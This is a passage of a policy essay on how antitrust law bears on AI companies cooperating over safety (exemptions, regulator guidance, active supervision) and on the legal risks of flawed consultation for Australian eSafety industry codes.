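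Amodei had foreseen the problem, writing in his essay that the government did not need to take part in the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work.

They could both be right about different kinds of work. Two companies that share a method for detecting stolen passwords are unlikely to need a waiver, but they run a much greater legal risk if they discuss how long each should delay its next model.

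### Exemption, guidance or supervision?

Supporters of a clearer legal position say fear of prosecution can discourage useful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that companies may avoid them because of antitrust law. A March 2026 analysis in Lawfare suggests that Congress could create safe harbours for this work, perhaps modelled on an existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

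It is hard to measure how much cooperation antitrust law prevents. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models but included only those already released publicly. Antitrust concerns may discourage similar work on unreleased models. But companies also have good reason to keep those models from competitors to protect trade secrets, so this example is weak evidence that antitrust law is the obstacle.

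The political response to an antitrust exemption for AI companies has been mixed. Some senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

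The two requests may be consistent, because a company might want cooperation now and regulation later. But if Congress granted the exemption and never passed the regulation, the companies would be free to choose limits that suited them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they too want safety talks to go ahead under a suitable structure.

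In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They were contributors to a business group's website, so they may not represent antitrust experts in general. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

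The Justice Department and the FTC are updating their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the agencies to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wants clearer advice on joint standards and safety testing.

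Guidance should be enough for most testing and information sharing. It is a poor basis for a joint slowdown, which is much closer to the agreements antitrust law exists to prevent. If the danger is serious enough to justify a slowdown, a public authority should order it and decide when it ends. Companies could supply evidence about the danger without negotiating with each other over how much to slow down.

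A regulator's approval can also reduce the antitrust risk, but only if the regulator examines the rules properly. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a state licensing board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held that the board could not claim the state's immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervised it. The supervisor had to review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them. A state that let AI developers write binding rules would probably need to supervise them in the same way.

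The regulator can also reduce the legal risk of drafting. It can ask for rules on specified hazards, keep prices and release dates off the agenda, publish minutes and invite smaller developers. It could also follow the European Union and appoint independent drafters, so that competitors don't have to negotiate the text among themselves.

### When the consultation was flawed

In Australia, eSafety can register a code only if it is satisfied that the industry association consulted the public properly. Suppose an association publishes a draft code on chatbots for 30 days but forgets to include an important appendix for the first ten. Nobody complains, and eSafety registers the code. Two years later, a company, possibly a member of that association, ignores a direction to comply and faces a large penalty. It now has a strong incentive to search the consultation records for mistakes and argue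 that the code was never valid.

The company might well lose. The legal test is whether the Commissioner was satisfied with the consultation, so a court might ask only whether she had reasonable grounds for being satisfied. But even a weak argument can delay a case, and a successful one could undermine every direction that eSafety has issued under the code.

Replacing the codes with a duty of care does not remove this risk immediately. The Australian Government's September draft implied that the codes would end in late 2027, but repealing an Australian law does not normally cancel liability for earlier breaches, and eSafety has six years to go to court. A judge could therefore be examining a 2024 consultation as late as 2033.

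American horseracing has already had a dispute of this kind, about how the Authority reached a decision. The Authority based racetracks' fees partly on the prize money they offered, despite objections from the industry. Churchill Downs challenged the formula after receiving a bill for about $2 million. In April 2026 a federal court in Kentucky found the formula "arbitrary and capricious" under the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. The Authority has changed the formula, but FBT Gibbons reports further challenges over fees from earlier years.

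A legislature can deal with mistakes in old codes by passing a law that declares the codes valid. This would stop a company from escaping a child-protection rule because of a missing appendix. But a law that excused every mistake would also protect a code whose drafters had ignored the public altogether. That would be especially unfair in Australia, where the public has no right to ask the tribunal to review a code's registration. A better law would excuse only mistakes that did not deprive anyone of a real chance to comment.

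For future codes, the legislature could set a short deadline for challenging the consultation, so that companies could not hold back their objections until they faced enforcement. The regulator could also collect the comments itself, as the FTC does for horseracing rules. It would then know whether the public had seen the whole draft, and would read the objections before the industry could summarise them.
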